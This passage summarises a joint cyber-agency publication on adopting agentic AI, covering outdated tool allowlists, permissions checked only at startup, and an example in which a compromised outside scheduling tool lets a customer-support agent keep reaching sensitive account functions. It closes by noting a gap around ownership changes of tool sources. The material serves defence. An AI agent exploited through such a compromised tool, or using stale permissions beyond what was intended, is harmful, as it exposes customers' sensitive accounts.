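The most detailed advice on agents' tool lists is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint publication by six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies warn that an outdated allowlist can give an agent more access than anyone intended, and they warn against software that checks a permission only at startup and then relies on the old answer. In their example, an attacker compromises an outside scheduling tool that a customer-support agent uses. The agent can still reach sensitive account functions because nothing checks its permission again.

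The agencies recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and regularly checking that these are secure. They also want companies to keep a register of trusted outside components, put expiry dates on permissions that one agent passes to another, and require human approval for high-stakes actions. For now, they advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information.

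Their recommendations for outside components don't specify how often to repeat the checks, and they don't mention changes of ownership. A company could follow them by confirming that a tool is current and comes from a source on its register, and still not notice that the source's account name now belongs to someone else.
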